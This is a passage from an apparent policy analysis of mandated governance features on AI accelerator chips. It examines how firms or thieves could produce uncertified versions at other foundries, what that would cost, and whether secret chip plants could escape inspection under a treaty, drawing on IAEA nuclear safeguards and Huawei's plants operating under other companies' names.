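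The worry applies to two other actors. One is a firm that sells a certified version of its chip and orders a version without the feature from a different foundry. It has the source code and the engineers who wrote it. The other is a thief who has some of another firm's code, or only the finished layout, and none of its engineers.

### Why a finished layout works at only one plant

Design software assembles a chip's layout from a cell library, a catalogue of small predrawn circuits such as logic gates. Engineers measure how fast each cell runs on one foundry's process, and the software arranges millions of cells to suit those speeds. The foundry also sets rules for how wide wires must be and how close together they can run. The same shapes would break another foundry's rules, and the signals would arrive at the wrong times.

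O'Reilly's *Porting Designs to New Processes* describes a fairly simple move, shrinking a chip from one process to the next by reducing every transistor dimension in proportion. Even then, engineers have to measure the transistors and gates again, because resistance and other electrical properties do not shrink in the same proportion. Moving from TSMC to SMIC is harder, because SMIC has to split its finest patterns between several exposures and therefore needs different layout rules.

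Engineers can reuse a design's source code at a new foundry. They map it to that foundry's cell library, replace the memory arrays and the circuits that connect to other chips, redo the layout and wiring, and check the timing. Then they buy new masks and test the first chips.

Software can do some of this work. Synopsys describes a tool that moved one of Samsung's circuits from a 14-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one. An engineer first had to match the devices and layers of the old process to those of the new one, and the tool then adjusted the circuit for hundreds of operating conditions. The example is one small analogue circuit, so it is weak evidence of how fast a whole accelerator could be moved, but such tools will probably make moves cheaper.

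Tesla is already ordering one accelerator from two foundries. Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung and TSMC* quotes Elon Musk as saying the AI5 would come in "slightly different versions" because the two companies turn designs into physical form differently. Tesla wants its software to work identically on both. TrendForce's *Musk Confirms AI5 Tape-Out, but Wrong TSMC Tag Triggers Social Media Mix-Up* reports that Tesla had finished the design and sent it for manufacture by April 2026. A firm that wanted to avoid a governance feature could follow the same plan, though Tesla has no such feature to avoid.

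### What another version would cost

The best published figures come from MetaX, a Shanghai company that designs GPUs. Its draft prospectus (2025) puts the usual time from design to mass production at two to three years. MetaX budgets 1.37 billion yuan (about $200 million) for its second generation of general-purpose GPUs and 2.04 billion yuan (about $300 million) for its third. CSIS gave a higher figure, over $500 million, for a leading AI chip at 5 nanometres.

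These are the costs of new chips. A firm that moved its chip to another foundry could reuse its own source code and skip much of the early design work, so the move should cost less. The table uses the three figures as upper estimates and divides each by different numbers of chips.

| Chips made | $200 million | $300 million | $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $4,000 each | $6,000 each | $10,000 each |
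| 200,000 | $1,000 each | $1,500 each | $2,500 each |
| 1 million | $200 each | $300 each | $500 each |

If the feature added 5% to the cost of a $30,000 accelerator, leaving it out would save $1,500. A firm would need to sell 200,000 chips to recover a redesign cost of $300 million. It would need to sell many more if SMIC made them, because a much smaller share of SMIC's dies work than of TSMC's. A firm would therefore order a version without the feature only for customers who refused to buy a chip with it, not to save money.

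Small designers have even less reason to try. *Samsung's foundry customers reportedly flock to TSMC* (Tom's Hardware) suggests that using two foundries may be too expensive for them. The three firms it describes switched foundries when starting a new generation of products, which avoids paying to redesign a finished chip.

### How quickly a firm could move

MetaX has already had to change foundries. In November 2024, American sanctions stopped its original foundry from making its C500 chip, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Chip Leaders Ride IPO Wave Amid Drive for Tech Self-Sufficiency* (2025). This is consistent with MetaX's prospectus, which lists an unnamed supplier that sold it about 400 million yuan of wafers and processing in 2024 but was no longer among its five largest suppliers in the first quarter of 2025.

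MetaX had prepared for the loss of the C500 by starting work on its next chip, the C600, which was designed for an all-Chinese supply chain. Red Hot Cyber's *Made in China! Muxi presents the Xiyun C600 general-purpose GPU* (2025) dates the start of that work to February 2024, nine months before the sanctions stopped production of the C500. MetaX unveiled the C600 in October 2025, 20 months after the work began.

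The C600 is a new chip, not a copy of the C500, so simply moving a design might take less time. For a regulator, it matters more that MetaX started early. If a firm develops certified and uncertified versions together, as Tesla is doing with its two versions of the AI5, both could be ready at about the same time. The regulator could not count on two or three years' warning after the certified chip went on sale.

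### What a thief could do with the files

A thief who had only Nvidia's finished layout would have little use for it. The layout is designed for one TSMC process, so SMIC could not make the chip from it, and TSMC would question an unknown customer who submitted Nvidia's design.

Source code would be more useful, but the thief would still have to pay for most of the work a legitimate owner does when moving a chip. The thief would lack the people who knew why the design worked, and probably many of the tests they used to check it. Nvidia also buys some of its circuits and tools from other companies, and those suppliers would not help a thief adapt them.

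The newest designs are also a poor fit for SMIC. Nvidia's Rubin dies are about as large as a lithography machine can print. By Epoch AI's density figures, the same circuitry would need about twice the area on SMIC's best process. The thief would have to split each die into at least two, which means redesigning how data moves around the chip.

A government that stole Nvidia's source code would probably do better to give it to Huawei's engineers, who could use its best ideas in the next Ascend. That could harm coverage by making uncertified chips faster. Nvidia couldn't prevent this by making the feature hard to leave out of its own design, because the Ascend would never have had the feature.

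### Tying the feature to the chip's ordinary work

Petrie's proposal is meant to make the feature hard to separate from the rest of the chip. Each of his thousands of security blocks performs a simple job that the chip needs, and stops doing it when the licence runs out. Designers can choose from many such jobs, so they can put the blocks where timing is less critical. Petrie also suggests using several kinds of block with different cryptography, so that one flaw would not unlock the whole chip.

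This would help against a thief who has only the layout. If the thief got a plant to print the layout unchanged, the chips would be locked, and only the authoriser could issue licences for them. To get an unlocked chip, the thief would have to understand the design almost as well as its designers. The protection is weaker against a thief who has the source code, and it does not work against the design's owner, who can order a version that does those jobs in the ordinary way.

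Reviews of hardware security are pessimistic about how long any on-chip protection would last. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects on-chip mechanisms to have unfixable design flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, which could include replacing millions of chips. One expert interviewed for it said that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device that guards cryptographic keys) they had got hold of. This is one person's recollection, and it conflicts with Petrie and Aarne's finding that nobody had publicly broken the four top-rated modules.

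The record of protected areas inside ordinary processors is better documented, and it is poor. Ansari points to repeated attacks on Intel's SGX, which is supposed to shield a program from the rest of the computer. He also cites an industry group's warning that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the chip. Petrie's mix of block designs would reduce this risk, but nobody has tested it on a working accelerator.

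These weaknesses concern finished chips that have the feature, so they are a tampering problem rather than a coverage gap. They also make a redesign less likely, because a government that could defeat the feature on chips it already owned would have no reason to spend $300 million on a version without it.

Tying the feature to the chip's work also burdens honest firms and their auditors. Petrie and Aarne warn that deep integration makes a feature harder to move from one accelerator to another. A firm like Tesla would have to fit the blocks into two layouts, and outside auditors would have to check both. A simple, self-contained block would be much easier to move and inspect, but also easier to leave out.

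### Software licences, circuit blocks and foundry checks

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which sell most chip-design software, could require customers to include the circuitry in every covered accelerator and stop renewing the licences of any customer that did not. This would be hard to enforce because customers keep their designs on their own computers, so a software company would usually learn of a violation only from a foundry or an employee.

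American rules already bar these companies from supplying Huawei without a licence, but many other Chinese designers can still buy the software. MetaX says in its prospectus that some of its design software ultimately comes from foreign suppliers. In May 2025, Washington widened the licence requirement to cover sales of design software to China, then dropped the wider requirement in early July.

Huawei's design of the Ascend 950 is good evidence that cutting off access to design software does not stop a determined designer. Its engineers evidently had enough software to do the work, whether old copies of American programs or Chinese replacements.

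Suppliers of licensed circuit blocks have narrower leverage. Designers often buy ready-made circuits for standard jobs, such as connecting a chip to a server. A high-speed connection block designed for TSMC's process will not work at SMIC, so a firm moving its chip there would need a new one, and the supplier could refuse to provide it. MetaX designs its own GPU core but still buys some foreign interface blocks. Chinese companies now offer high-speed interface blocks too, so a refusal would probably delay a Chinese designer rather than stop it.

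Foundry checks are the strongest of the three levers because no one can make a chip without submitting its layout. They already reach many Chinese firms. Moore Threads, another Chinese GPU designer, lost access to TSMC when the US government put it on the Entity List in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Since January 2025, the foundry due-diligence rule has also required foundries outside China to presume that a Chinese designer's advanced chip needs a licence, and Chinese designers can no longer rebut that presumption.

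But these checks only limit whom a foundry can serve. They don't control what its chips contain, and a firm that TSMC turns away can go to SMIC. Moore Threads says the restrictions have pushed Chinese companies to move faster to domestic suppliers. That is bad for a mandate, since a Chinese-designed chip made by TSMC could at least have carried the feature.

All three levers would work much better on an American firm that wanted to make an uncertified version of its accelerator. Such a firm needs the software, the circuit blocks and an advanced foundry, and it has to obey American law. SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020, so the firm would need a licence even to send it the design. A regulator could also refuse to certify any of the firm's accelerators while the firm sold an uncertified version elsewhere.

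### How large the gap is

Chinese designs that never had the feature are a much larger source of uncertified accelerators. Suppliers shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that the Chinese designer Enflame cites in its reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Chinese companies supplied about 41% of them, or 1.6 million, and Huawei supplied the most.

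Enflame is the kind of firm that might one day sell a certified version of a card abroad and an uncertified one at home. It relies on foreign suppliers for some parts and services, but is developing later products with Chinese manufacturers and has reserved some of their capacity. It says Chinese suppliers still need to improve their yields. Enflame sold 66,000 cards, about 4% of the Chinese total, so the effect would be small even if every card it sold in China were an uncertified version of a certified design.

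A stolen or second design made in China might not increase the number of uncertified accelerators. It would need high-bandwidth memory from the same limited supply as the Ascends, so each chip would probably replace an Ascend. It would add computing power only if it did more with each stack of memory. The Ascends with high-bandwidth memory account for about 490,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If a better design got 50% more computing power from the same memory, the gain would be about 245,000, less than a quarter of what Chinese plants will produce that year. In practice, a redesign would take too long to affect 2026, and few designs would suit SMIC so well.

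The gap could be much larger outside China if the mandate covered only TSMC. A designer could then order a million chips without the feature from Samsung or Intel, and the redesign would add only $200 to $500 per chip. If each chip matched an H100, the order would supply almost as much uncertified computing power as all of China's plants will in 2026. Extending the mandate to every advanced foundry outside China would therefore do more to close this gap than making the feature harder to remove.

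## Whether a secret chip plant could stay hidden

Foundry checks work only at plants that inspectors know about. A country could join an agreement, open its known plants to inspectors and make uncertified accelerators somewhere else.

SMIC poses a different problem today. The locations of its plants are well known, as is roughly what they make, but China has accepted no mandate, so nobody has the right to inspect them. India, Pakistan and Israel are the closest nuclear comparison, since they never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Better detection would not bring SMIC under a mandate, just as it would not bring those countries into the treaty.

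Undeclared plants start to matter once a country has joined a mandate. If China agreed to one, inspectors could cover SMIC's known production lines, but other governments would then worry about lines they had not seen. Iraq is a comparable case, because it secretly built nuclear facilities despite having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Inspectors who checked only declared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country reports the location and amount of its nuclear material, and inspectors measure the material to check the report. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no case in about 50 years of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under one of these agreements.

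But negotiators designed the agreements for known sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while their agreements were in force, without the IAEA noticing. Iraq came close to making a weapon. Inspectors uncovered most of its programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

The IAEA could already ask for a "special inspection" of a suspicious place, but in practice it asked only when it had credible evidence of a violation. It did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel bombed a building that news reports described as a possible reactor.

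### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a country can accept on top of its safeguards agreement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the protocol's aim as assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities".

A country that accepts the Protocol has to declare its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. These declarations are useful even if the country lies, because an inspector who finds an undeclared centrifuge workshop has good reason to suspect a secret enrichment plant. Before the Protocol, the country had no duty to mention the workshop.

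Inspectors can visit any of these places with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to visit any other location in the country to take environmental samples, and can look around if the samples are inconclusive. If the country says it cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way, such as at a neighbouring site.

An inspector takes a sample by wiping a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of nuclear material. Baker describes how inspectors sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found particles of processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain.

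The IAEA counted 144 countries with the Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025, including 138 with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six, including China, are nuclear-armed countries with narrower arrangements. Somalia and Guinea then joined, raising the 138 to 140 by June 2026, according to a statement to the agency's board by Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna. Dozens of countries still have a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol; there were 47 at the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

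Even with the Protocol, inspectors can take years to reach a conclusion. Baker notes that for 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements had undeclared nuclear activities.

### How Iran's declared plants went out of sight

Verification can suffer when a country withdraws its cooperation, as Iran's case shows. Iran notified the IAEA that it would stop applying the Protocol on 23 February 2021, according to a timeline by ABC 17 News. Later that year, the agency's director general told its board that Iran's decision to abandon its commitments had "seriously undermined" verification (IAEA, 2021).

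Israel and the United States then attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA has had no access to key facilities since. Its inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month, for the first time in 20 years. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and the IAEA does not know what has happened to it since.

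According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was. Inspectors had planned to visit the day after the declaration, but attacks prevented the visit.

A chip agreement could fail in the same way, and the uncertainty would grow faster. If inspectors lost access to SMIC while it was making Ascend 950s from 10,000 wafers a month, the uncounted stock could grow by about 70,000 H100-equivalents a month, assuming 26% of the dies worked and Huawei had enough memory for them.

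### Who found the secret nuclear plants

Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's own routine work was not the main reason it started investigating in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, inspectors acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq they had special powers.

Almost all of these cases involved countries without the Protocol in force. They are good evidence that inspectors who can visit only declared sites will miss secret ones, but weak evidence of what inspectors can find under the Protocol. The Protocol's record doesn't settle this either, because Baker knows of no country that tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or bomb material while applying it. The Protocol may deter cheating, or countries that plan to cheat may not sign it.

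Baker thinks intelligence tips are irreplaceable even with the Additional Protocol, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has no spies and far less information of its own than governments have. But a tip from a rival government is easy to dismiss as propaganda, and the Protocol helps by letting neutral inspectors check it. A chip agreement would need both the tips and the right to act on them quickly. The MIRI draft treaty lets China or the United States veto such visits, which makes it closer to the agency's old special inspections than to the Protocol.

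Tips can also come late. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had destroyed it.

### Three ways to make chips in secret

Baker adapts the nuclear methods to chip plants and considers three ways a country could produce accelerators without reporting them.

| What the country does | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Under-reports the output of a declared plant | Put meters on the machines or their power supply; track the plant's purchases of materials; watch everything that leaves the site |
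| Runs undeclared machines inside a declared plant | Search for extra machines; compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms; track purchases of machines and materials; watch the entrances and exits |
| Builds an undeclared plant | Look for construction with satellites and other intelligence; track the sales of companies that supply chip plants; inspect suspicious sites |

Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable, because a cheat would have to get past at least two checks on any route, and further checks would look for the finished chips in data centres. The nuclear versions of these checks have also worked well, but some of the checks would be much harder to apply to chips.

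Under-reporting how many dies work is probably the easiest way to cheat. If SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950 and 26% of the dies worked, it could report 23% and hide enough dies for about 200,000 accelerators a year, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Tracking materials would not reveal this because every wafer would be reported, and neither would meters on the lithography machines, which count wafers, not working dies. Inspectors would have to watch the testing machines that separate good dies from bad ones and the destruction of the bad ones.

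Inspectors at a plant's gates would also struggle to spot chips leaving, because chips are so small. Allowing for packaging losses, 200,000 accelerators need about 500,000 dies, which would together weigh roughly 360 kilograms and fit in a small van. American and Soviet inspectors once monitored the exits of a few missile factories, but missiles are many metres long. A later treaty dropped that monitoring, reportedly because it cost a lot and added little.

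Mandating the feature on the logic die would make this kind of cheating less useful, because a licence scheme could keep stolen dies locked. SMIC would have to use different masks for some wafers to leave the feature out, and inspectors could count and seal the masks.

Hidden machines at a declared plant are hard to rule out because a large plant has hundreds of machines in one room, and engineers constantly move and replace them. Inspectors would need the serial number of every important machine, which is one reason Aarne and Petrie want a register of these machines.

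### What a chip plant looks like from outside

A large chip plant is very hard to hide. The cleanroom needs a wide building with heavy foundations and a huge air-handling system. The plant needs its own substation, a water-purification works and a steady supply of nitrogen and toxic gases. Many of the machines come from only a few companies, which usually send engineers to install and service them.

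But even a small plant could threaten a treaty. At the yields used above, about 1,150 wafers a month would be enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents a year. The table compares such a plant with one that processes 30,000 wafers a month. The figures are rough. They assume that each wafer needs 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, 8 tonnes of water and 50 exposures on the most advanced lithography machines SMIC can use, and that each machine makes 200 exposures an hour.

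| Sign | 30,000 wafers a month | 1,150 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 80 megawatts | 3 megawatts or more |
| Water | 8,000 tonnes a day | 300 tonnes a day |
| Advanced lithography machines | At least 10 | One, plus a spare |
| Gases | Its own nitrogen plant | Deliveries by truck |
| Staff | Thousands | A few hundred |
| Building | A new site, visible from space | Could fit inside an existing factory |

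The small plant would be expensive and inefficient. It would need at least one of nearly every kind of machine a large plant has, and most would stand idle much of the time. Its engineers would get less practice, so fewer of the dies would probably work. These drawbacks would not deter a government that wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents badly enough.

Machines and staff would be better clues to a plant this size than electricity and water, since many ordinary factories use as much of both. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs regular spare parts, and its manufacturer knows where it went. The plant would also have to recruit engineers, and SMIC would notice if several dozen of its best people left for an employer nobody could name. Inspectors might hear about these departures if an agreement let them interview staff.

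The finished chips might reveal the plant before any of these signs did. If they used as much power per H100-equivalent as Huawei's Horinger site, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 megawatts, far more than the plant that made them. That could make the cluster easier to detect than the plant, but splitting it among many small sites would remove most of that advantage.

To make 200,000 Ascend 950DTs, the plant would also have to obtain 800,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, not counting losses, without leaving a gap in the memory makers' accounts. It could avoid needing these stacks by using slower memory, as the 950PR does.

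### Scher and Thiergart's rating

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of intelligence agencies searching for unregistered chip plants as "High", their top rating, and think governments could have such a search working in under a year. They argue that building a chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult" and that whistleblower programmes and international rules might be enough to detect one. They also point out that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, so governments could keep track of them.

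The "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle to trying the method. It is not an estimate of how often the method would find a secret plant. They also assume that governments care about the problem as much as the United States cared about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of their ratings.

They are less optimistic about tracking raw materials and machine parts. They rate this "Medium" and expect it to take one to three years, partly because it is unclear whether the materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. For example, plants that make chips for washing machines also buy wafers and nitrogen.

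According to one argument, tracking the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses, along with other critical components, could prevent secret chip production for years. This argument is strong for the most advanced chips but much weaker for Ascends, because SMIC makes them with older machines that are already in many Chinese plants. China could set aside a few of these machines before an agreement took effect and report that it had scrapped them. It is also developing its own lithography machines, so inspectors would eventually need access to Chinese toolmakers as well as chip plants.

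Scher and Thiergart also warn that very capable AI systems might eventually invent new ways to make advanced chips. Monitoring today's supply chain would then no longer be enough.

### Huawei's plants under other names

Huawei's chip plants are a partial test of whether a secret plant could stay hidden. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association that Huawei was building a secret network of plants under other companies' names. The association said Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three more. The arrangement could let Huawei buy American machines indirectly, despite the export ban.

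The association dated Huawei's move into chip production to 2022, so the industry noticed within about a year. The Commerce Department took longer to act. It put Pengxinwei, one of the suspected companies, on the Entity List in December 2022, but did not add several others, including SwaySure, until December 2024. By then Huawei had been able to buy chipmaking equipment on a large scale for most of a year. In May 2025 the Financial Times used satellite images to describe three linked plants in Shenzhen, one run by Huawei and the others by SwaySure and the toolmaker SiCarrier. Huawei has denied links to those two companies.

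This is encouraging evidence that large plants can be detected. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's plants were still not producing in volume in September 2025, so outsiders knew about the network at least two years before it reached volume production. An inspection agency with the right to visit could have done a lot in that time.

But the companies hid only Huawei's role. The buildings were in plain view, and foreign suppliers knew where they were delivering machines. A plant hidden from a treaty would have no company name on the gate, and its machines might come from a line that had supposedly closed. The case also provides no evidence about plants that nobody has found. It suggests that a government could not hide a new full-sized plant for long, but it is little help in judging whether a government could hide a small line inside an existing factory.

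### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The biggest difference from nuclear material is that chips leave no radioactive trace. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI of the environmental sampling used in nuclear inspections. Uranium particles can stay on a wall after the equipment has gone, so a country that moves its centrifuges before a visit can still be caught. A country that moved its chipmaking machines would leave an empty cleanroom, and cleanrooms have many innocent uses. The closest substitute is taking a chip apart, as TechInsights did with Huawei's Ascend 910B, but someone has to get hold of a chip first, and chips from a secret plant might never leave a secret data centre.

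An undeclared chip plant is also less incriminating than an undeclared nuclear one. Countries rarely have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, but a company that makes power electronics might fail to declare a chip line because its lawyers misread the rules. Inspectors would have to examine the masks and wafers to learn what the line makes, and the plant's owner would want to keep both private.

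A secret packaging line would be even harder to find than a secret foundry, because it needs fewer and older machines and could occupy one floor of an existing packaging house. Inspectors would do better to account for every logic die and memory stack than to search for the building. This works if the dies come from declared foundries, but not if a secret plant both makes and packages them.

A secret plant would also be easier to hide if it used an older process. A 14-nanometre line can make chips like Nvidia's V100, and a large cluster of those could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit. It needs fewer exposures per wafer than a line running SMIC's N+3 process, and far more engineers know how to run a 14-nanometre line. Plants that make ordinary chips already own much of the equipment, so a country could convert part of such a plant without buying anything that a supplier would report.

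Baker points out that a few companies control the supply of advanced chips, while uranium and the equipment to process it are spread much more widely. This is one advantage in controlling chips, and it is largest when a new plant still has to buy its machines. It is smallest in China, which already owns enough machines to equip many small production lines, so an agreement with China would depend heavily on how completely inspectors could count those machines at the start.
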